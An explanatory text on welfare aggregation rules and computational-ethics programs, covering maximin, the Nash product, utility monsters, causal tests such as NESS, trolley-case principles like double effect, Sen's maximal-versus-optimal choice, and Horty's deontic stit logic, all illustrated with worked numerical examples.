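The average and the sum can rank options differently only if the options involve different numbers of people. Leximin differs from maximin when options have the same lowest score. It then compares the next-lowest scores, so it prefers (4, 9) to (4, 5), while maximin is indifferent. A priority-weighted sum can use any function that rises more and more slowly, and the choice of function can change the ranking. With the power 0.8 instead of the square root (power 0.5), X scores 6.80 and Y scores 6.66.

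The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. Harsanyi had argued that an impartial person ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them, and that a rational person who did this would maximise average utility. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they are, but he thought they shouldn't assign probabilities to being each person, and would choose to protect whoever ends up worst off.

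These rules require different things of the utility scales. If we triple all of the second person's numbers, the option with the larger sum changes from X to Y (19 to 12), but Y still has the larger product (60 to 27). If we instead add 10 to that person's original numbers, X still has the larger sum (20 to 19), but the option with the larger product changes from Y to X (99 to 60). The product rule therefore needs an agreed zero but not a shared unit. It also fails for negative utilities, since two people at −2 and −3 have a product of 6. Maximin needs comparable levels, because applying it requires identifying who is worst off.

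### The utility monster and the many small harms

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more utility from any resource than anyone else does. Suppose an ordinary person gets 1 unit from an apple and the monster gets 100. Both start at zero, and we have ten apples to divide between them.

| Rule | Apples for the person | Apples for the monster |
|---|---|---|
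| Sum | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Nash product | 5 | 5 |
| Maximin | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives the utility monster all the apples, and taking square roots first barely helps. Maximin handles this case well, but it would keep giving apples to a miserable creature that gains almost nothing from each one. Maximizing the product splits the apples equally however efficiently the monster turns them into utility, because rescaling one individual's utility doesn't change which split has the highest product. An equal split looks less attractive if the "monster" is a person in great pain and the apples are doses of a painkiller.

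Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can really imagine such a being, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable. Digital minds that were much better than people at turning resources into happiness would make the case less hypothetical. Designers can also rule out monsters by limiting the scale. Jeremy could never recognise one, because no pleasure in its tables scores above 2. Mongin and Pivato mention a more principled version, in which everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1. But this assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is equally large for everyone, which may be false.

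The sum also lets many small harms outweigh a grave one. Suppose a hospital network has a power cut, and its control system can run either one patient's ventilator or the air conditioning for everyone else. Everyone starts at 10,000 units. Death would take the patient down to 1, and a hot night would lower each of the others by 1 unit. The sum favours the air conditioning once there are 10,000 other patients. Using square roots raises that threshold to about 19,800, and using the product raises it to about 92,100. Maximin keeps the ventilator on for any number of patients, but it would do so even if each of the others lost a limb as a result.

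To many people, letting someone die for the sake of air conditioning seems monstrous, however many people it keeps comfortable. Harsanyi's premises provide the best argument for allowing it. Suppose nobody knows yet which of 20,000 patients will need the ventilator. Running the air conditioning gives each of them a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 9,999 units, an expected loss of about half a unit. If the ventilator runs instead, nearly all of them lose a whole unit. Everyone is better off in expectation with the air conditioning, and people accept small risks of death for small comforts, as when they drive to a restaurant. Someone who still wants to save the patient has to explain why knowing who the patient is now matters so much.

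### Combining values

A similar problem arises when a single person or designer cares about several values. A weighted sum trades every value against every other at a fixed rate. Lexical priority ranks the values and uses a lower one only when options tie on all the higher ones.

Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, distrust weighted sums because the numbers can introduce arbitrary choices. They rank three job-recommendation systems by privacy, fairness and performance, using only the order of the systems on each value. A voting rule combines values of equal importance. Under Copeland's rule, for instance, a system scores a point for each rival it beats on more values than it loses on, and half a point for a tie. The designer can also give some groups of values priority over others. The second system comes last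 if fairness and privacy together take priority over performance, but ties for first if fairness and performance take priority over privacy. The result therefore still depends on the designer's judgement, through the order of priority instead of the weights.

Their priority rule also has a flaw. As written, it treats two systems as equal overall whenever they tie in the top group, so the lower groups never break the tie. When fairness comes first and privacy second, the second and third systems tie on fairness and the third is better on privacy, yet the published ranking places them equally. Ordinary lexical priority would rank the third system higher.

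A designer who doesn't want to commit to either method can compute the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This removes clearly inferior options but usually leaves many that are hard to compare. Suppose three systems score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on accuracy and privacy. All three are on the front. A weighted sum never picks the balanced system, because if the weights add up to 1, that system scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. Ranking the systems by the product or the minimum of their scores does pick it.

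### Learning to maximise a welfare function

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying to get a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. In the multi-objective version, each step produces a list of rewards, one for each value or person. Programmers commonly combine the list into one number with a weighted sum. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, object that this can't capture goals such as the Nash product or maximin. Their method optimises welfare functions of this kind directly, using recorded data and no new trials. It keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data, where its estimates are more reliable. They report that it was fairer than existing methods on several benchmarks.

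Other researchers use the generalised Gini function, which economists devised to measure income inequality. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights. With weights of 1 and ½, our option X scores 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and Y scores 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximin is the special case where only the lowest return has weight. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the minimum, the Gini function and the Nash product over the expected returns of several agents that learn at the same time. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) covers agents that repeatedly choose from a fixed set of options with unknown rewards. Its fair solution assigns each option a probability of being chosen so as to maximise the product of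 the agents' expected rewards.

Multiplying people's expected returns can rank policies differently from taking the expected product of their returns. Suppose a policy flips a fair coin to decide whether two people get (10, 0) or (0, 10). Their expected returns are (5, 5), with a product of 25, so the policy beats one that always gives (4, 4), with a product of 16. But every run of the coin-flip policy leaves one of them with nothing, so its expected product is 0, and by that measure (4, 4) is better. Sums don't cause this conflict, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

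Mongin and Pivato give a less extreme case. In one prospect, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. In another, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first prospect and 44.5 from the second, so a rule based on expected utilities ranks the first higher. But a rule that adds the square roots of the utilities people end up with ranks the second higher, because the sum is 13 rather than 12 however the coin lands. Which calculation is right depends on what the policy is for. If the same two people face the coin a thousand times, their luck will roughly even out and the expected returns will describe their lives fairly well. If a single toss decides who gets a kidney, Diamond's question returns of whether a fair chance is worth anything to the loser.

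Using expected returns can also lead a program to abandon its plan partway through. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them. There are also two units of money. One unit is worth 2 to a person, and two are worth 3. To maximise the product of expected utilities, the program should flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7, for a product of 49. But after the flip, sticking to the plan yields 12 × 2 = 24, while giving the loser all the money yields 10 × 3 = 30, so a program that recalculates at that point will switch. Epstein and Segal's solution is to update the welfare function after the flip to account for what each person could have won. The original plan then scores 172 and the change scores 156.

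### Finding out whose preferences to add

All of these rules start with a list of people and their utilities. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks how a program could get that list from a purely physical description of the world. Preference utilitarianism requires satisfying preferences as far as possible, but such a description has no labels for agents or preferences.

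His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose states change step by step under a fixed rule. Any pattern on a finite set of cells counts as a structure, and any structure might be an agent. To find out what a structure s wants, Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about the goal for which someone might have chosen s. Bayes' theorem gives its probability:

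P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is high if s is unusually good at achieving u. This rules out goals that almost anything would achieve, such as increasing entropy. P(u) is higher for simpler goals, so that the program doesn't attribute to a rock the complex goal of being exactly where it is.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about some odd organism: that it seeks light (prior 0.1) and that it doesn't care about anything (prior 0.9). If the probability of choosing this organism is 0.09 on the first hypothesis and 0.001 on the second, then the probability that it seeks light is 0.009 / 0.0099, or about 91%. The organism's welfare is the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by these probabilities and applied to the whole history h of the world. The total to maximise is:

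Σ P(u | s) · u(h), summed over every time step, every structure s at that step and every utility function u

For a structure without real goals, most of the probability should fall on "don't care" functions, which don't affect any choice, so nobody has to decide in advance which things are alive, conscious or persons.

The formula has the same problem of comparing people. Oesterheld points out that u and 2u describe the same preferences but that 2u counts twice as much in the sum, and he sets the matter aside. The formula also seems to count some agents many times. An agent that lasts for a thousand steps enters the sum a thousand times, and an agent plus one stray cell beside it is another structure, possibly with much the same goals.

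Oesterheld himself worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total. This is hard to check because the formula is incomputable, so no program could calculate its value exactly, even for a simulated world.

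## Which consequences count, and whether it matters how they come about

The simplest rule adds up the weights of everything an option leads to. Before a program can do that, someone has to define "leads to", and the definition can change which option ranks first.

Berreby and colleagues' program for the three experimental treatments follows a chain from each action to the facts it makes true, then to the events those facts trigger, and so on. It counts every event on the chain as a consequence of the action.

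Treatment Gamma has the longest chain. In the program, giving Gamma leads to 20 cures and 30 deaths, and the deaths lead to another 30 cures because those patients receive organs from the dead. Counting the whole chain gives Gamma 20 − 30 + 30 = 20 points, which beats Beta's 5. If the program counted only the treatment's direct effects, Gamma would score −10 and Beta would win.

### Omissions and other people's choices

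This definition covers only events that occur after an action. Suppose a robot can either wade into a pond to rescue a drowning child, which will ruin a sensor (weight −1), or stay on the bank, in which case the child will die (weight −100). If the robot wades in, the ruined sensor is the only consequence counted, because the death never occurs. If it stays on the bank, it performs no action, so the death isn't a consequence of an action. The rule therefore ranks staying on the bank (0) above wading in (−1).

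Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, fill this gap by treating omissions as events. An omission occurs when an agent could perform a particular action and doesn't. Its causal effects are the opposite of the action's, so failing to rescue the child leaves the child in the water, which leads to the child's death. Berreby and colleagues also distinguish four relations between an action or omission and a later event.

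| | The later event is automatic | The later event is someone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It helps to bring the event about | Causes | Enables |
| It stops the event from coming about | Prevents | Excludes |

An action prevents an event if it removes one of the event's preconditions, every other precondition holds, and the event doesn't occur. The second condition keeps the program from counting an action as prevention when the event couldn't have happened anyway. For example, stopping a car prevents a collision only if someone was in the road.

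A designer who uses both additions has to avoid counting the same death twice. Suppose the rescue would destroy equipment with weight −150. By the designer's own weights, the rescue isn't worth it, since the death has weight −100. But if the program adds 100 to the rescue's score for preventing the death and also subtracts 100 from the score of staying put for causing it, rescuing scores −50 and staying put scores −100, so the robot attempts the rescue.

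The distinction between causing and enabling matters when a harm depends on someone else's decision. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. John enables Pat's action, which causes the harm. Suppose a household robot is in John's place, answering Pat's question is worth 1 because it is helpful, and the harm to Sam is worth −10. The 2017 definition makes no exception for other people's actions, so answering scores −9 and the robot should refuse. If only caused events count, answering scores 1 and the robot should answer. Adding one line of code that treats whatever an enabled action causes as also caused by the enabler brings the score back to −9. Berreby and colleagues make this line optional because legal philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice causes the crime.

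For a consequentialist choosing what to do, the extra line looks right. Sam is hurt just as badly either way, and a robot that ignored what Pat would do with the answer would also hand a gun to a man who had said whom he meant to shoot. But the extra line also lets other people control the robot with threats. If someone threatens to hurt Sam unless the robot unlocks a door, Sam's injury becomes a consequence of leaving the door locked.

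### Harms with more than one cause

The "but-for" test used in law, an alternative to chains, can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same harm. Under this test, an act caused a harm only if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, give a standard counterexample. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with another rock and would have shattered it if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that she didn't break it.

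*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) works through a case with higher stakes. Two factories, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines, stand by a lake that supplies a village with drinking water. Automated agents decide when each factory starts production. The medicine factory's wastewater treatment has broken down, so the waste from either factory is enough to pollute the lake beyond what the village's water plant can treat. If both factories start at once, the village loses its water, and by the but-for test neither is to blame.

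They replace it with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), from the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition caused an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Their program applies the test in an action language, a formal language for describing how events change facts. It works backwards from the loss of water to the failure of the water plant, then to the pollution, the discharge and finally the decisions to start production. At each step, an event counts as a cause of a fact only if the fact was false before, the event made it true, and the fact stayed true until it had its effect.

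When both factories start together, the waste from each belongs to a set that is sufficient for the discharge, so both are causes. When the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, its waste has already put the lake over the limit by the time the medicine factory's waste arrives, so only the loudspeaker factory is a cause.

To see what this does to a ranking, suppose the loudspeakers are worth 20, the medicines 60 and the loss of water −100.

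| Factories that start | Total value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Loudspeakers only | −80 |
| Medicines only | −40 |
| Both | −20 |

If each agent expects the other to start and compares the totals, both will start, because −20 is better than −40 or −80. Yet it would have been better still if both had stayed shut. If each agent instead adds up what it would cause when both start together, the loudspeaker factory scores 20 − 100 = −80 and the medicine factory scores 60 − 100 = −40, so both stay shut and the village keeps its water. But this method counts the same loss twice, and it gives the wrong answer when one agent can't influence the other. If the loudspeaker factory is going to start at the same moment whatever happens, keeping the medicine factory shut gives up 60 without saving the village's water.

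Sarmiento and colleagues don't propose using causes as a ranking by themselves. They want a purely factual account of who caused what, and they leave it to a later step to decide how much responsibility each cause carries. The tests that Berreby and colleagues added in 2018 could serve in that later step. Their program simulates other ways the events could have gone and asks four questions about each choice:

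1. Would the outcome have occurred if this choice had been different and everyone else had acted the same, as far as possible?
2. Could the outcome have come about in any way without this choice?
3. Was the outcome bound to happen without this choice, whatever anyone did?
4. Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get in to turn it off, has made a fire unavoidable. That isn't true if the cook expects the next baker to turn it off, even if the baker doesn't come and the kitchen burns down.

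A "yes" to the third question often reduces blame, but not always. A gangster who commits a murder on his boss's orders can truthfully say that another member of the gang would have done it, and most of us would still condemn him. A rule that compares totals has trouble with this case because the victim dies whether or not this gangster accepts the job, so accepting scores higher if his fee has any value.

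### The trolley and the footbridge

A program can rank options by valuing everything that is true at the end, without deciding what caused what. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, do this for two thought experiments. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body stops the trolley and he dies.

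Both models give the five people a joint utility of 5 if they live and −5 if they die. The one person is worth 1 alive and −1 dead. The trolley moves by itself at fixed times, so the agent can only act at the start or do nothing. The final states are worth:

Acting: 5 − 1 = 4

Doing nothing: 1 − 5 = −4

These sums are the same in both cases, so the utilitarian principle requires both pulling the lever and pushing the man. The footbridge model assigns the act of pushing a utility of −1, but this principle ignores the utilities of actions. Applying it also doesn't require treating omissions as separate events, because the final state after doing nothing already includes the five deaths.

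Sarmiento and colleagues object to methods that compare the state of the world before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the man on the side track before the trolley gets there, such a method attributes his death to the bystander. This is a good objection to using the method to assign blame, but it doesn't change the ranking of the options. The man is dead at the end of both, so pulling the lever still ranks higher, with a score of 4 against −6 for doing nothing.

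Other principles do depend on what the agent brought about. Under the do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible only if every bad fact in its final state would still hold whatever combination of the plan's actions the agent skipped. Pulling and pushing both fail, since skipping either would leave the one person alive. Doing nothing passes, because there is no action to skip.

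The program has to try skipping every combination of actions because actions in a plan can undo each other. Suppose a robot finds a broken vase, mends it and then breaks it again. If the robot skipped both actions, the vase would still be broken. But skipping only the second would leave it mended, so the plan is impermissible.

This test clears the bystander of the hitman's murder, but it has the same flaw as the but-for test. If we model the other factory as starting at a fixed time, the village loses its water whether or not our factory starts. Both factories therefore satisfy do-no-harm.

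A stricter principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids leaving a harm in place if any available plan would avoid it. In each of the two trolley cases, it forbids both acting and doing nothing, because each option leads to a death that the other would have avoided. A robot that followed only this principle would have no permissible option, whereas one that picks the option with the highest total from a finite list always has at least one.

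### Harm as a means

In trolley problems, most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, according to research cited by Berreby and colleagues. To reproduce this pattern, Lindner and colleagues use a do-no-instrumental-harm principle, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. To test whether a harm is a means, they remove the harmful effect from the plan but keep the actions. The harm is a means if some way of removing it makes the goal fail.

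In the trolley case, the five survive even if we delete the death on the side track, so the death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, if we delete the effect "man dead on the track", the man stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a means, which makes pushing him impermissible.

The verdict depends heavily on how the modeller describes the harm. "Dead on the track" combines being on the track, which stops the trolley, with being dead, which does not help stop it. If the model treated these as separate facts, deleting only the death would leave a living man whose body still stopped the trolley, so the five would survive and pushing him would pass the test. A supporter of the principle will say that nobody can separate the two in real life, but the program would then need a rule about which facts to keep together.

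The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, combines a ban on harmful means with several other conditions. In the version of Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has positive utility. Applying their definitions to both cases gives these verdicts:

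| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Doing nothing fails double effect because it ends at −4 and doesn't reach the goal, so the person on the footbridge has no permissible option. Whether an action's utility is positive, as the doctrine requires, also depends on where the modeller puts zero. If survival were worth 0 and each death −1, pulling the lever would end at −1 and fail the doctrine's test, even though it saves five people. Utilitarianism would still favour pulling the lever, since −1 is better than −5.

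The two groups disagree about why pushing the man is wrong. In Lindner and colleagues' model, a push is bad in itself, so pushing him fails two conditions. Berreby and colleagues think a push, unlike a lie or a theft, is not wrong in itself. In their 2015 program, pushing the man fails because the trolley's collision with him, a bad event, prevents its collision with the five.

Their 2017 program has a broader test for means, which rules out any action with a bad consequence that leads to a good one. Suppose a drug cures a patient's infection but gives her a rash, and the rash happens to lead to a scan that detects a tumour early. The program would forbid the drug, even though the doctor wasn't using the rash to achieve anything. The test used by Lindner and colleagues would allow it, because the infection would clear up without the rash.

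### Using people, and ranking within constraints

Treatment Gamma ranked first by helpfulness, but Berreby and colleagues found that the doctrine of double effect permits only Beta. Alpha does more harm than good, and Gamma cures some patients by means of other patients' deaths, using their organs. Critics of consequentialism think its rule of choice fails to account for this use of deaths as a means. The rule would rank Gamma the same if the drug itself cured all 50, because the same numbers of people would be cured and killed.

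A consequentialist can reply, as in the ventilator case, by asking what people would choose before they knew which position they would be in. Suppose six workers drew lots to decide who would stand on the bridge and which five would be on the track. Each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the rule were to push the person on the bridge, and a one in six chance if the rule were not to push. A ban on pushing protects one person from being used, but five others die, and they could fairly ask why their deaths should count for less just because nobody needed to use them.

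Consequentialists can also explain why pushing seems wrong. Outside thought experiments, nobody can be sure that a body will stop a trolley, and people willing to push strangers off bridges are dangerous. Fewer people would soon go to a hospital that treated dying patients as a source of organs. These are reasons for building a machine that never pushes anyone, even if pushing would occasionally be right by the objective criterion. They don't fully answer the critics, who think it would be wrong to push the man even if it were certain to work and nobody ever found out.

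A designer who agrees with the critics can keep the ranking but restrict what goes into it. Berreby and colleagues describe a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that first rules out intentional killing and then eliminates the remaining options with worse consequences. (They complain that the programmer has to label each killing as intentional or not by hand, which leaves the hardest part of the moral reasoning outside the program.) In general, let K be the set of options that satisfy every constraint. Then:

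Option a is permissible if and only if a is in K and K contains no option b with V(b) > V(a).

If the constraint is do-no-instrumental-harm, both options in the trolley case are in K, so the agent should pull the lever. In the footbridge case, only doing nothing is in K, so it is permissible despite its value of −4. This gives the verdicts most people want and avoids the dead end of double effect.

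How well the hybrid works depends on its constraints. Berreby and colleagues also coded a version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Their code forbids any action that has an effect on people that it doesn't aim at. It rules out all three treatments, and it would rule out a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. Failing to cure someone isn't using them as a means, so the code is much stricter than Kant's rule. If every option breaks a constraint, K is empty and the program needs a further rule for choosing among violations.

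An absolute constraint also forbids pushing the man to save a million people. A designer who finds that unacceptable can replace the constraint with a large negative weight. Suppose n workers are on the track, each person counts as 1 if alive and −1 if dead, and using someone as a means subtracts 10 points. Pushing scores n − 1 − 10 and doing nothing scores 1 − n. With five workers, doing nothing scores higher (−4 against −6). With six, the options tie at −5, and with seven, pushing scores higher (−4 against −6). The designer has to justify the 10-point penalty like any other weight.

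Even a very large weight doesn't have the same effect as a constraint. Suppose a villain will push five people off bridges unless the robot pushes one. If pushing someone is a bad outcome with a heavy weight, one push is better than five, so the robot should do it. Robert Nozick called this way of treating rights a "utilitarianism of rights", and contrasted it with "side constraints", which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. A robot with a side constraint against pushing people refuses, and the villain pushes the five. Defenders of the constraint would say that the villain is responsible for those deaths, which relies on the distinction between causing a harm and leaving someone else free to cause it.

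## Choosing an option that nothing outranks

The rules so far permit an option if no other permitted candidate has a higher total. When every option has a single number, this means picking the best one. But some rankings leave pairs of options unranked, and then a machine may have several options that no other option outranks, but no best option.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that such cases matter because an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". In the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two haystacks, can't decide which is better, and starves. If the donkey insists on a haystack that it knows to be at least as good as the other, it has no reason to move. But it can eat from either haystack if it only wants to avoid options that are clearly worse than another, since that rules out only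 starving.

### Maximal and optimal options

Let x ≽ y mean that x is at least as good as y. Option x outranks option y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Then, for a set S of available options:

x is maximal if S contains no y with y ≻ x

x is optimal if x ≽ y for every y in S

Every optimal option is maximal, because if x is at least as good as y, y can't outrank x. The reverse is true if the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose x is maximal and y is any other option. By completeness, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If only y ≽ x held, y would outrank x, and x wouldn't be maximal. So x ≽ y for every y, which makes x optimal.

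Suppose a robot in a care home can follow one of three night routines. The staff score each routine for privacy and safety, but they can't say how much privacy a unit of safety is worth. One routine therefore counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both.

| Routine | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

B outranks C because it scores higher on both values. A has more privacy than B but less safety, so neither outranks the other. A and B are both maximal (they form the Pareto front), and no routine is optimal.

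A doesn't outrank C either, even though the rule permits A and forbids C. C is impermissible only because B is available, and it would become permissible if B stopped working. So a permissible option needn't be better than every impermissible one.

The staff can rule out C without agreeing on an exchange rate, because B beats it at every rate. To choose between A and B, they would need to know whether privacy matters more than 1.5 times as much as safety. If it does, A has the higher weighted sum, and if it matters less than that, B does.

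Treating A and B as tied would be a mistake. In *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's idea, Gray compares saving a life with winning either of two sums of money, one slightly larger than the other. Someone may be unable to rank saving the life against either sum, though the larger sum is obviously better than the smaller. If saving the life and winning the smaller sum were equally good, winning the larger sum would have to be better than saving the life. When all three options are available, saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal, and no option is optimal. Similarly, raising A's privacy score to 6 would make A better than it was, but still not better than B.

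If there are finitely many options and the ranking is transitive (x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z), the maximal and optimal options differ only when some maximal options are incomparable. So if there is only one maximal option, it is optimal.

Some infinite lists have no maximal option. Suppose a robot can leave a cheese to mature for any number of days, and each extra day improves it. Whatever day the robot chooses, waiting one day longer would have been better.

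### The verdicts on the three treatments

The act-utilitarian rule in the 2017 program by Berreby and colleagues permits an action unless another action has a greater weight, so the permissible actions are the maximal ones. The weights are numbers, so the ranking is complete and every maximal action is also optimal.

Berreby and colleagues' program can permit more than one action, although they write that theories comparing options "yield a unique permissible action". Suppose a fourth treatment, Delta, cures 40 of 100 patients, kills 20 and leaves 40 unchanged. It scores 20 by helpfulness, the same as Gamma. Neither outweighs the other, so the program permits both. By the right to life, Delta scores 60 and ties with Alpha. A doctor who wanted to satisfy both theories of the good could choose Delta, but would miss it if the program stopped at the first permissible action it found.

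The "otherwise" in the rule is risky because it makes an action permissible whenever the program fails to show that another action has a greater weight. The program searches for an action's total among the numbers that the programmer has declared. If a disastrous action scores −500 and the declared numbers stop at −100, the program finds no total for it, can't show that any other action outweighs it, and so counts it as permissible.

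The program has four other consequentialist rules. The weakest forbids an action only if it has bad consequences and no good ones. The benefits-against-costs rule forbids an action if its total is negative. The least-bad-consequence rule forbids an action if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other action. The rule-utilitarian version adds up the totals of all the actions that fall under a general rule, and forbids all of them if the sum is negative. They give these verdicts on the original three treatments:

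| Rule of choice | Permitted, by helpfulness | Permitted, by right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely bad actions | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Benefits against costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Act utilitarian | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarian | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |

The least-bad-consequence rule picks Alpha under both theories because it ignores cures, and Alpha kills the fewest patients. This result depends on the program treating all the deaths from one treatment as a single event, with a weight of −20 for Alpha and −30 for Gamma. If the programmer had made each death a separate event, the worst consequence of every treatment would have been one death, with a weight of −1, and the rule would have permitted all three.

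The code also gives the wrong answer if the programmer lists leaving patients untreated as an action with no consequences. That action then has no worst consequence to compare with the 20 deaths from Alpha, so the program still permits Alpha. A doctor who wanted to avoid the worst outcomes would surely expect the rule to forbid Alpha.

The rule-utilitarian program is permissive for a different reason. All three treatments fall under the rule of giving "uncertain cures". Their helpfulness totals add up to −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so the program permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. Berreby and colleagues describe rule utilitarianism as finding the moral rule with the best consequences, but the code only checks that the sum isn't negative, without comparing the rule with any alternative.

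### What changes when an option is added

Berreby and colleagues distinguish rules that compare an action with its alternatives from rules that judge each action by itself. They put the least-bad-consequence, act-utilitarian and rule-utilitarian rules in the first group and the other two in the second.

Suppose we add a new treatment, Epsilon, to the original three. It cures 45 patients, kills 15 and leaves 40 unchanged, so its helpfulness score is 30. The act-utilitarian rule now permits only Epsilon, and Gamma becomes impermissible although nothing about Gamma has changed. Alpha likewise becomes impermissible under the least-bad-consequence rule. The benefits-against-costs rule permits Epsilon and still permits Beta and Gamma.

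Oddly, under rule utilitarianism, adding a bad option can rule out the others. If the new treatment instead cures 5 patients and kills 30, its score of −25 lowers the sum for "uncertain cures" to −5, and the program forbids all four treatments. Under the act-utilitarian rule, adding a bad option does not affect the others.

Both approaches have drawbacks. The benefits-against-costs rule forbids every option when each does more harm than good, while act utilitarianism permits the least harmful one. The benefits-against-costs rule also lets a doctor choose Beta when Gamma would do more good for the same money and time. Under act utilitarianism, someone who controls the list of alternatives can change the verdict by removing the option that would have won.

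When a program combines rules, the order in which it applies them can change the result. Berreby and colleagues suggest that some theories need others to complement them. Suppose a designer wants a treatment that does more good than harm and whose worst consequence is the least bad. If the program applies the two rules separately, no treatment passes both, since Beta and Gamma pass only the first and Alpha passes only the second. If the program first removes treatments with negative totals and then compares the worst consequences of the rest, it chooses Beta, which kills fewer people than Gamma. If it compares worst consequences first, only Alpha remains, and the program then rejects it for doing more harm than good.

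New options also help distinguish ties from incomparability. In the care home, the rule permits both A and B. Suppose the manufacturer adds a routine D that scores 4 for privacy and 5 for safety. D outranks B but not A, so the rule still permits A but no longer permits B. If A and B had been equally good, any option better than B would also have been better than A, and the rule would have permitted neither.

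All this assumes that the ranking stays the same when the list of options changes. Sen argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For instance, a polite guest might take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one for somebody else. Adding more apples then makes it permissible to take one, which can't happen if "apple" and "no apple" have a fixed ranking. A programmer can deal with this by treating "took the last apple" as a separate outcome, but only if they anticipate that it matters.

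### Horty's "ought"

A ranking of actions may also be incomplete because their results depend on what other people do. The philosopher John Horty designed a rule for this situation, set out most fully in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Deontic logics deal with obligation and permission. Horty's is a "stit" logic, short for "sees to it that", which describes what agents bring about.

In this logic, time branches, so at any moment many courses of events are still possible. Horty calls these histories, and each has a value. An agent's action narrows down the possible histories but usually doesn't leave just one, because the rest depends on chance and on other agents. A state here is one way everyone and everything else could behave at that moment.

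Action K′ dominates action K if two conditions hold. In every state, each history that K′ leaves open is at least as good as each history that K leaves open. And in some state, a history that K′ leaves open is better than one that K leaves open. An action is permissible if no available action dominates it. (Horty calls such actions optimal, but in Sen's terms they are maximal.)

Suppose two robots look after Ruth and Omar at night. Both patients ring for help at once. The robots can't communicate, and the one we are programming has three options, with these values:

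| Our robot | The other robot goes to Ruth | The other robot goes to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to Ruth | 5 | 10 |
| Goes to Omar | 10 | 5 |
| Stays at its charger | 5 | 5 |

Going to Ruth dominates staying at the charger, because it is just as good if the other robot goes to Ruth and better if the other robot goes to Omar. Going to Omar also dominates staying there. Neither visit dominates the other, so both are permissible.

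Under Horty's definition, when there are finitely many actions, an agent ought to see to it that something is true if every undominated action guarantees it. Our robot ought to visit a patient, because both of its permissible actions guarantee that. It has no obligation to visit Ruth in particular, or Omar in particular.

Horty developed this definition partly in response to a gambling case. You have $5 and can either keep it or make a bet that leaves you with $10 or nothing. Under an older approach, whatever happens in the best possible history ought to happen. In the best history you bet and win, so you ought to bet. This is bad advice if you don't know that you will win. Under Horty's definition, neither action dominates the other, because betting is better if you would win and worse if you would lose, so both are permissible.

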